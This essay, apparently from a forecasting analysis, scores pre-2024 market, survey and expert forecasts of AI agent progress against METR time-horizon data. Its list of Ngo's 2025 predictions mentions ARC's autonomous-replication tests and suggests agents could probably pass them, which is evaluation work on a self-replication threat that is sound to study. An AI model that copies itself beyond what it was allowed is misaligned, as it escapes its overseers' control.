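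Traders objected that the market was about whether AI had reached the standard by the deadline, not whether it was close. They were right, and on the plain wording the answer was no. Nobody had shown an AI doing this reliably, and METR put the best 50% time horizon of late 2024 at about half an hour. Settling at 25% also changes the scores. A 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 if the market settles at no, but only 0.02 if it settles at 25%. Someone who correctly bet on no when the market stood at 20% would have lost money.

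Manifold's *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt*, which had the same deadline, was open by 19 March 2023. The AI was given one written request and about $100, and had to do everything else itself, including arranging the hosting and, if needed, buying a web address. The creator added conditions in March and April 2023 and again in July 2024. When a trader asked which requests would count, the creator pasted in and adopted ChatGPT's answer, which required the AI to succeed on 80–90% of a representative set of requests.

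One trader thought that Framer, a website-building service, already met the original conditions, and he sold all his shares at a loss so he could argue the point without a stake in it. The creator disagreed because Framer's demonstration had no working links to other pages and could not copy the style of a reference site. Another trader called this kind of market "default no" because traders were really betting on whether the creator would ever feel forced to admit that the thing worked. Near the deadline, the price was 14%, but it is impossible to tell from the price alone how much of the doubt was about AI and how much was about the creator's judgment.

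The table gives the pre-2024 questions that bear most directly on agents or on long pieces of work.

| Subject | Opened | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that write programs | December 2016 | Median November 2026 | July 2021 | Too late |
| AIs that program AIs | About 2017 | Median April 2028 | In dispute | Not scorable |
| General AI | August 2020 | Median in the early 2030s at the end of 2023 | None yet | Still open |
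| Agent improves itself by July 2023 | May 2023 | 1% | No | Brier score 0.0001 |
| Working programs of 50,000 lines | June 2023 | Median July 2026 | Annulled | Not scorable |
| Web front-end by the end of 2024 | Before October 2023 | 28–47% | Settled at 25%; no on the plain wording | Brier score 0.08–0.22 on the plain wording |

Only one of the four questions that asked for a date has resolved, and its median forecast was too late. The crowd favored the correct answer on both yes-or-no questions, though without much confidence on the front-end one. This is too few questions to show whether forecasters were generally too cautious or too optimistic about agents.

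### What the wording does

Few of these questions produce a usable score. Two markets on agents, for example, opened in 2024, so they don't count as pre-2024 forecasts.

The creator of Manifold's AutoGPT market had planned to settle it by personally trying the agents. One example task was summarising the state of an industry, which an agent should do better than a model with a single search. The creator also suggested another test, whether agents would be worth using instead of the plain model for a significant portion of tasks. An agent could pass one test and fail the other. On 27 December the market price was 17%, while the creator was leaning towards settling at 50% or 75%. The traders may have doubted the agents, doubted that the creator would be lenient, or both.

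Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* was about whether AI would go from 50% success on tasks of 15–60 minutes to 50% on tasks of one to four hours in less than a year. The creator said the measurements would come from OpenAI, METR and other large AI organisations, and promised not to trade. The background section links to pages from August 2024, so the market was created that month or later.

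METR reports a single time horizon for each model, not success rates for ranges of task length, so in 2025 the market's creator replaced each range with its geometric mean, 30 minutes and two hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes in October 2024 and GPT-5 passed two hours ten months later, in August 2025, so the market resolved yes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a minute short of the first threshold, but starting from a later model would only shorten the interval. Using the top of each range also gives a yes, because o3 passed one hour in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours that November.

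Going from 30 minutes to two hours takes two doublings, so the market would resolve yes only if the doubling time was under six months. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the two doublings would have taken 14 months and the market would have resolved no. Few pre-2024 forecasts can be converted into a rate of progress this easily.

A creator who judges the result personally can still write a good question. Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024), from about January of that year, was about agents that operate ordinary computer programs by clicking and reading the screen. The creator would put on a blindfold and tell an agent, by voice, to settle the market as yes. If this took more than 30 minutes, the answer would be no. The market resolved no. Grugett, in *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us in a year?*, described a small change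 to Manifold's own software in a paragraph and wanted a version he could merge after a few comments, within 30 minutes and fairly reliably. The market had 334 traders and resolved yes. The 30-minute limit covers the whole process, however, and doesn't measure how long a programmer would need.

Questions that join two abilities with "or" have a different problem, because a yes doesn't show which ability was achieved. In Manifold's *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm*, an AI could qualify by planning and revising a project for a non-trivial time, such as 30 minutes, or by controlling a user's computer or online accounts, for instance to buy something on Amazon. The market resolved no at the end of 2024, so in the creator's view no eligible AI had done either.

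### Why few questions had a task length

A question writer in 2023 had no good way to check a forecast about day-long tasks. SWE-bench and GAIA came out only that autumn and had short tasks, and METR's time horizons followed in 2025. Resolving a play-money question about eight-hour jobs would have required collecting the jobs, paying people to do them, and testing agents on them. The front-end market's creator said that pointing to a benchmark would have been much easier than writing criteria himself.

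Agents were also new. The criteria for Metaculus' general AI question were written when language models could answer an exam question or write a function, but few people tried to make one carry out a project. Auto-GPT came out only nine months before the end of 2023, which left little time for questions about agents to appear, and early users were mainly asking whether such programs worked at all.

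Professional question writers also focused on measures other than task length. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 6 December 2023) is a long list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned to improve its picture of future AI progress. Its questions on the speed of progress mostly concern computing power, spending, benchmark scores and the share of human work that AI could automate. The last of these comes closest to task length. To measure it, someone would estimate how many fewer hours people would need at a later date to produce everything they produced in 2023. One example is secretarial work, perhaps 95% of which has disappeared since 1960 as people began to write their own emails.

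This measure uses human time, but adds it up across the economy. A million five-minute jobs count as much as 83,000 hours of long projects, so AI could automate a large share of work without finishing a long task. Sempere also expected that settling such a question might take a small research project. For questions with no clear answer, the list proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would make a considered judgement.

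Questions about how long agents could work appeared once there was a way to measure this or a company had named it as a goal. Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024) concerned agents that could reliably work over several days, which OpenAI called level 3. It opened on 20 August 2024, and its only forecaster gave a median of May 2025. By 2026, a Manifold creator was offering a market on METR's longest time horizon on 1 January 2027, which is listed in Accrue's *Markets by Benthamite*.

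### How the platforms did on other AI questions

Few questions about agents have resolved, so the platforms' record on other AI questions is the best evidence of how far to trust their forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear results. The questions covered computing power, economic indicators, the number of papers in some areas of machine learning, and the best scores on benchmarks.

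To look for bias, Prieto checked where each result fell within the crowd's probability distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, results are spread evenly across its percentiles, and they were when all the questions were taken together. When Prieto split the questions by type, however, the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. It had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but this could be due to chance.

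This looks like an early version of the gap between METR's horizons and field evidence, with fast progress on well-defined tests and slower change elsewhere. Prieto considered that explanation but was cautious about it, because one of the computing measures tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after. The benchmark finding, the most relevant one here, suggests that the dates pre-2024 crowds forecast for agents' test results were more likely to be too late than too early. It gives no reason to expect the same error about agents' work in offices.

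The forecasts contained some information, but not much. Prieto used a log score, which rewards a forecaster for putting a lot of probability close to the true figure. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 across all the site's resolved numerical questions, even though the tournament had prize money. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often very wrong, and the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

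Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. That is encouraging for questions with deadlines in 2024 or 2025, but it is not a basis for forecasting 2040. Having more forecasters didn't help, though each question already had between 25 and 100, so a few more would probably add little. In a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, possibly because they were better forecasters or had easier questions.

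### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-run questions, and 89 experts on AI or other risks. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Because long-run questions would take decades to resolve, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards people for predicting what other capable forecasters will say.

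The question on "advanced AI" resembled Metaculus' question on general AI. It required a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level coding problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Unlike the general AI question, it did not require the system to build a model car. Hadshar notes that it was therefore harder than Metaculus' question on weakly general AI and easier than the one on general AI.

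| Forecasters, 31 October 2022 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, advanced AI | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts, advanced AI | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts (nine people), advanced AI | 2046 | 2029–2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2040 | – |

The superforecasters' date was thus 20 years later than Metaculus's, even though it was for an easier system. Some participants discounted Metaculus because they thought it was too optimistic about AI, and pointed to earlier forecasts that had failed, including ones by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Others argued that the trend of improvement with scale might break, that generalising to new situations is hard, or that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Those who gave earlier dates cited recent progress and expected the trend to continue. Discussion brought the superforecasters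 closer together but widened the spread of the AI experts' median dates by 35%.

Another question was when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, compared with 3% and 45.5% for all experts. Like the AutoGPT market, this question depends on one person's judgment.

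The same people also gave different answers to similar questions. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. They had given a higher probability, 20.5%, to Bostrom's announcement by 2050. The experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100, and one person could not consistently believe both. These are group medians, so not every member was necessarily inconsistent, but a scorer who treats one answer as "the superforecasters' view" can shift the forecast by decades.

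None of the XPT's AI dates can be counted as wrong yet, and none of the criteria include a long unassisted task. Fast progress is most likely to prove the superforecasters wrong, because their 90% interval for a system that meets the four criteria starts in 2035. The experts' interval starts in 2029.

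## Scoring the 2023 survey of AI researchers

Only nine of the Persuasion Tournament's forecasters were AI experts. A year later, in October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered similar questions in a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their forecasts, which count as pre-2024 even though the paper came out in January 2024. Three of the questions describe tasks that need an agent: building a website that takes payments, fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data), and replicating a machine-learning paper.

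### Who answered, and how

The survey team emailed people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. The team paid respondents $50 for a survey it estimated would take 16 minutes. People from industry were less likely to respond than academics, which matters a little here because companies build most of the leading agents. The team found no sign that this kind of bias had much effect on the results.

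Each respondent gave dates for four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if a top, well-funded laboratory could get an AI to do it within a year of deciding to try, even if no laboratory would choose to.

Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The survey's median date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

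This method is weakest for dates close to 2023. Someone in the second group who expected AI to be able to do a task within three years could only express this by giving a high probability for 2033, and the fitted curve then determined how much of that probability fell before 2028. A median date of 2028 therefore depends partly on the curve.

### Three jobs for an agent

All three questions rule out any further human input after the instructions.

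| Job | What the survey required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Payment website | Build a site from scratch to given specifications, with front end, back end and secure payment integration | 2028 at the latest |
| Fine-tuning | From a one-sentence description, download an open-source language model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark | 2028 at the latest |
| Replication | Repeat a study from a leading machine-learning conference to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 |

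AI Impacts describes the first two tasks as feasible "within five years". Replication was one of the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) puts the other 33 within ten years.

The survey counts a job as feasible once a company could build an agent to do it within a year, so a scorer should subtract a year from the date of any demonstration. If a company releases an agent in April 2026 that can do a job, the job was feasible by April 2025 at the latest.

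A shop's website connected to an existing payment company should count as the payment website in the survey question, although the paper's abstract calls it a "payment processing site", which could suggest a rival to the companies that move money between banks. A developer might build a simple shop site of this kind in two working days. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in April 2026, so the job was probably feasible by April 2025, and the survey's date is about three years too late.

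METR's estimates of the longest horizons are uncertain, but a laboratory given a year could train an agent for this one kind of job, which should be easier than reaching a 16-hour horizon on all of METR's tasks. The survey's date would be too late even if the first agent able to build such a site appeared at the end of 2027.

Agents may not be able to build a payment site reliably. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Extending a line through OpenAI's results for two task lengths gives about 20% for a two-day job. The rate may be higher for a new website, because the agent has no old code to understand, as it does in much of the work at OpenAI. But a payment site can pass every test and still have a security hole that exposes its customers, and a shop owner who can't read code has no way to notice it.

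**Fine-tuning.** This is the easiest of the three tasks. It follows a standard recipe and might take a specialist three hours, not counting training time. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, so the task was feasible by then at the latest, and the forecast of 2028 is more than two years too late.

The task was arguably feasible when the researchers answered. The wording doesn't require a general agent, so a laboratory could have written a program that picks a model and a public data set to suit the description and runs the usual training procedure. Any improvement on the benchmark counts, and the wording doesn't forbid training on the test questions. Respondents who said 2028 may have had a more useful system in mind. OpenAI's data are the better guide to such a system. In those data, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, which is too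 low to call reliable.

Replicating a short paper with published code might take a person a few days, and replicating a large one without code might take months. If a typical replication takes a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, it is far longer than anything METR can measure, and the METR and OpenAI data described so far don't settle whether agents can do it. The survey's forecast for this task is still open.

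The survey's 2035 date will very probably turn out too late. Going from 12 hours, the best horizon in February 2026, to 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, agents would get there in April 2028. If real work trails the benchmarks by a year and a half, that becomes October 2029, more than five years before the survey's date. The survey would be right only if doublings slowed to about one every 27 months from now on.

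The best reason to expect a longer wait is that replication requires judgment. A replicator has to decide which of a paper's claims matter, and whether a slightly different result comes from an error in the paper or in the replication. In METR's newest tests, agents do worse on work that no program can check. But much of replication is checkable, since the paper states the numbers the replicator should get. Designing a new study requires more judgment, and respondents' forecast for designing one and writing it up for a leading conference was 19 years, or 2042.

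The scoring table below also gives the doubling time each date implies, starting from GPT-4's five-minute horizon in March 2023. The human times are rough assumptions.

| Job | Human time | Implied doubling time | Feasible for a well-resourced laboratory | Reliable in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment website | 16 hours | About 8 months | Too late | Not yet |
| Fine-tuning | 3 hours | About 12 months | Too late | Not yet |
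| Replication | 160 hours | About 14 months | Still open, probably too late | Not yet |

Horizons have doubled about every five months since GPT-4. The respondents' dates imply slower progress for all three jobs and a different pace for each, so the respondents evidently weren't working from one view of how fast agents would improve at longer tasks.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Respondents also answered two questions about AI in general. One was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, they were told to consider only feasibility and to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

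A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. The two dates ought to be close. Instead, they have been more than 60 years apart in all three surveys:

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for automating all jobs than for automating all tasks, but they suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have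 pictured employers actually replacing workers, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

The 2023 respondents expected machines to do every task better than people before AI research was fully automated, although AI research is itself made up of tasks.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, people who named a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave answers that combine to 17 years ahead, compared with 34 years for people who gave probabilities for fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in the raw answers. The median person asked for the 50% date said 20 years, but the median person asked about the chance within 20 years said 30%.

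These are framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently when its wording changes. They are largest when people have no settled opinion. Few AI researchers had worked out when machines would do every job, so the wording could move their answers by decades.

Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions and using the median of the individual curves instead of their average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has little confidence that the median is better, and is only moderately confident about combining the questions. He also replaced the gamma curves, which often can't pass through all three of a person's answers, with curves that can, but this hardly changed the combined result.

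These forecasts are all still unresolved. They are also of little use for judging progress on long tasks, since a machine could finish month-long software projects and still be unable to wire a house. Anyone comparing the researchers with the Metaculus crowd needs to state which survey question they are using, because the choice between 2047 and 2116 affects the result more than any difference between the two groups.

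### Do AI researchers err in one direction?

The 2016 survey is old enough to test. In it, 352 researchers gave forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and playing *Angry Birds*. Levermore (2023) checked the tasks in early 2023 and judged that ten had become feasible, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. He counted only five and a half years of forecasts, although six and a half had passed, to allow for the year in the survey's definition of "feasible".

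The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Putting every date 1.5 times further away would have worsened it to 0.26, and putting every date 1.5 times closer would have worsened it to 0.29, so they had judged the overall pace about right. They were less good at predicting which tasks would happen. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore had to decide many of the outcomes by judgment, and thought that anywhere from seven to 15 tasks might have happened.

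In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the same survey's median dates with what happened and found that six tasks came sooner than expected and six came later. The early ones included writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The late ones were three video games, folding laundry, translation and telephone banking.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander counts nine tasks that arrived before their median dates and none that arrived after. The result is lopsided partly because he did the count in 2023 and the survey's earliest median date was 2024, so no task could have been late yet.

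Other evidence against the 2022 respondents is stronger. AI had already done three of the nine tasks when they answered, including beating top professionals at poker, which an AI did in 2019 and they expected in 2027. ChatGPT did five more within about three months, though the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022, the typical median date moved only three years later.

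The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but their forecasts differed only a little from those in the survey 14 months before. The median dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later.

Researchers have mostly predicted advances in code and text too late, and advances in games and robots too early. For example, in 2016 they expected a laundry-folding machine by about 2021, and in 2022 they expected one by 2027. The 2016 results split evenly between early and late because these opposite errors offset each other, so the split is no reason to expect unbiased dates for agents, which work mainly with code and text.

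## Scoring individual researchers' forecasts

The researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates without reasons. Between 2021 and 2023, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts and explained them at length, so we can check their reasoning as well as their dates. Much of that reasoning concerns how long a task AI can complete without losing track of what it is doing, which METR began measuring only in 2025.

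### Ngo's scale of AGI by task length

Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought it was becoming unhelpful to treat AGI as a line that a system has either crossed or not. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t per task. The AI can take as long as it needs.

| Time t | Tasks at that level |
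|---|---|
| One second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Sitting exams, giving legal opinions, doing online errands |
| One day | Developing new apps, negotiating business deals, reviewing scientific papers |
| One month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system |
| One year | Basically everything |

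The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts. In spring 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. He expected progress to longer tasks to be hard because the longer a language model runs, the further it gets from its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, which leaves less data to learn from.

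METR's time horizon resembles this scale but sets a lower bar. A one-hour horizon requires only 50% success on software tasks of that length, whereas a one-hour AGI has to beat most experts across nearly all kinds of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a one-hour horizon in February 2025, close to the date Ngo gave for a one-hour AGI. But METR estimates that horizons for vision-based computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, which would put the same model at about a minute on many online errands. Ngo's date was therefore too early by his own definition.

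Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the length of a job matters less than what it involves. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar (a laser-ranging device) might each take a month, but the lidar work requires building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet, which Byrnes thought language models would never manage. Ngo agreed that month-long tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but expected them to come closer together than people who didn't use his scale would guess. So far, the evidence on how unevenly these abilities develop favours Byrnes. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did far better on long software tasks with checkable answers than on shorter tasks that required judgment.

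In the same discussion Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away, in 2029 or 2030. He called the guess very haphazard and said he could be persuaded to double or halve the rate. Tenfold growth every 18 months is a doubling every 5.4 months, and METR's horizons doubled every 5.0 to 5.3 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Ngo started from one second, while METR put GPT-4 at about five minutes on software tasks. If he had started from five minutes, he would have predicted eight-hour software tasks for March 2026, a month after they arrived. His actual forecast covers most cognitive work and is still unresolved.

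Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slowly and then speed up. For nearly all intellectual tasks, he expected AI to reach about 100 seconds in 2025, compared with 25 seconds on Ngo's line, and 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) in 2026. He then expected AI to take over large parts of AI research, after which the scale would soon stop mattering. METR's doubling time has since shortened from about seven months over the long run to 3.6 months in its latest estimate, which fits Kokotajlo's curve better than a constant rate. But this is weak support for the steep part of his curve because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, the two forecasts stay close together until shortly before the take-off he predicted.

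### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed things he thought neural networks would probably be able to do by the end of 2025, and a few at which the best humans would still be better. He gave each prediction, but not the whole list together, a probability above 50%. His own guess for most of them was about nine months earlier, but he added time because other people would apply different standards.

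| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | On time for simple apps |
| AI passes the 2023 ARC tests of autonomous replication | Probably on time |
| AI beats any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes | Too early |
| AI makes coherent five-minute films | Too early |
| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Not scorable |
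| AI has human-level awareness of its own situation | Not scorable |
| AI beats any human at writing multi-step plans across many fields | Not scorable |
| AI does better than most peer reviewers | Not scorable |
| AIs cooperate on a complex task without multi-agent training | Not scorable |
| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Came true |
| The best humans are still better at novels, scientific breakthroughs and manual labour | Came true |

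Ngo's remaining prediction, about how many Americans would report romantic interactions with chatbots, has nothing to do with agents.

Ngo's prediction about apps doesn't specify a success rate, so the default of 50% applies. Cotra gives a simple browser game as an example of an eight-hour task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the end of 2025, a little over five hours, which implies a slightly less than even chance of success on such a game under METR's curve. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, well inside the half-year margin. By March, agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for the computer) and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would each have taken one person weeks or months. But these jobs had very exact specifications, so people or earlier software had already done much of the design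 that Ngo wanted the AI to do.

There is less evidence on distribution. An agent with access to a hosting account can put a web app online with a single command, but selling one takes more work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, mentions several simple story games on Steam that their sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspects that people did more for most of them than write a one-paragraph prompt. Ngo was therefore right about agents building and publishing simple apps, but too early if "autonomously" has to cover every step from the idea to the shop listing.

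His prediction about plans lasting several days is the clearest success. The evidence includes the five-hour horizon for software and a list Cotra published on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 of things she was pretty sure AI couldn't yet do. One was organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which means finding a date, tracking replies and ordering food within a budget. By August she was unsure whether agents could do that, but thought they were still far from organising a wedding for 100. She reasoned that there was a clear market for the service, and that she would have heard about the first wedding an AI planned from start to finish.

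Both of the failed predictions involve images. In January 2026 Cotra listed a four-minute video with two characters and a coherent plot among the things AI couldn't make. In August the best examples AI models found for her were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming, although she expected AI to succeed by the end of the year. The other failed prediction was about ten-minute office tasks. METR's ratio for vision-based computer use implies a 50% horizon of roughly three to eight minutes at the end of 2025. Ngo's standard was much stricter than 50% success, since AI had to beat any human at any such task.

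The verdict on the replication tests is inferred from task length. In 2023, METR's simple agents completed only the four easiest of 12 related tasks. By the end of 2025, agents' time horizons were more than 50 times longer, so they could probably have passed most of the ARC tests.

Most of the other predictions are hard to score because of their wording. Publishing a 50,000-word book could mean posting it online, which anyone can do, or having it accepted by a selective publisher, a much higher standard. Cotra still called agents' writing poor in August 2026. Ngo wanted to compare AI's business plans with human ones across all the firms that the consultancy McKinsey has advised, a test nobody is likely to run. Judging whether agents cooperate "without any multi-agent training" requires knowing how companies trained them, which they rarely disclose.

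Ngo predicted that AI would have proved at least one new theorem but that people would still be better at making scientific breakthroughs. This was correct at the forecast's target date but soon became outdated. By August 2026, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions.

Two of the four predictions came true, about what one would expect at slightly better than even odds. The best argument for Ngo's scale is that it got an important ordering right, since agents could write small programs well before they could stick to a plan for days. It was less useful for films and office software, where the length of the job was not the main difficulty.

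### Four, 13 and 40 years

In November 2023, Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Erdil of Epoch AI spent three hours discussing in writing why their forecasts differed so much. Their main question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published the conversation as *AI Timelines*.

The last column of the table shows the rate of progress each median implies if remote jobs require month-long tasks of 160 hours. That length is 10.9 doublings from GPT-4's five minutes in March 2023.

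| Forecaster | Median wait | Median year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | 5 months |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | 15 months |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | 45 months |

None of the three median dates has arrived yet. Kokotajlo's forecast implies almost exactly the doubling time METR measured up to February 2026, and at that pace AI would reach 160-hour software tasks in late 2027. But METR measures software tasks with clear instructions, while his forecast covers nearly every kind of remote work. Even for software, OpenAI's internal data trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half, so his date is more likely to be too early than the doubling time suggests. Cotra's and Erdil's dates can be right only if task horizons grow much more slowly than they have so far or something other than task length holds AI back for many years.

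Erdil's case for a long wait rested instead on doubts about the forecasting models Kokotajlo and Cotra used, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and when companies would have that much. He gave such models only a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and assumed the long wait typical of a technology that nobody has a concrete plan for building. He put a one-in-three chance on a wait of more than 75 years. He also distrusted his own ability to judge arguments with dramatic conclusions, which is a reasonable defence of a wide forecast but a poor basis for predicting what AI would do next.

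Erdil was more specific about the next ten years. He expected AI systems to still lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code that ran too slowly, and have poorer intuitions than engineers about which research to pursue. Agents have since made large gains in long chains of work and debugging, but METR still found weaknesses in their research judgment in its 2026 tests. Erdil also thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, but it took less than two.

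Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on most of the mechanics but not on how much would go wrong. Cotra expected companies to be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single training run within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by then. After that, she expected progress to slow because companies would need new chip factories as well as more money. She pointed out that uncertainty about almost any detail makes a four-year timeline less likely, because there is little room for things to go faster.

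Kokotajlo accepted that plans usually take longer than people expect, but said this applies to forecasts built from a series of imagined steps, not to extrapolated trends. Nobody halves the slope of a graph of computer speeds to allow for delays. He said he could easily imagine AGI in 2025 and had already doubled the remaining time to arrive at 2027. His distinction has held so far for measured task horizons, which have grown on trend or faster.

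Kokotajlo wrote a scenario ending with superintelligence in late 2026 to find out which events would change the forecasters' minds. Each forecaster then gave a probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage, assuming events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| If events had reached this stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| General-purpose agent that works in the background (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
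| Agents that millions treat as co-workers (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI that does machine-learning research by itself (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil jumped to 95% at the last stage because he took it to mean that AI could do nearly all the work of running a laboratory. He might hardly have changed his view for an AI that could only do the research and development. He would therefore treat an agent that was excellent at software but weak elsewhere as much less of a warning than Kokotajlo would.

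The participants reviewed the dialogue in early 2025, in comments below it. Erdil cut his median estimate from 40 years to 30 because some things, especially AI companies' revenue, had grown faster than he expected. He thought progress on long-context coherence and agency was still roughly on trend. Kokotajlo kept his forecast of 2027 and explained that the scenario had been only a year ahead of his median. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Kokotajlo had predicted somewhat too much progress for 2024 and Erdil clearly too little.

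Cotra's review is the most relevant to long tasks. She said agents had improved at tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had expected that by the end of 2024 they would reliably do moderately difficult 30-minute tasks but struggle with anything over an hour. Instead, several benchmarks suggested they could already do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours. A commenter replied that in one government evaluation using the cybersecurity test Cybench, the models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people longer than 40 minutes.

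METR's measurements also suggest that Cotra was too hard on herself. They put the best 50% horizon of late 2024 at about half an hour, close to what she remembered expecting. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the measured horizon was shorter than she expected. Her expectation can't count as a scored forecast because she described it only afterwards. She did admit to one clear error in the other direction: she had expected an agent that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it.

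### Would training on long tasks be the bottleneck?

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Kokotajlo was once about what AI would have to practise on. Under the horizon length hypothesis, an AI needs more computing power to get good at a task when feedback on that task is slower. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, whereas running a company may not give it for months or years. If the hypothesis is right, models trained to predict the next word will stall on long jobs until companies can afford huge amounts of practice at them.

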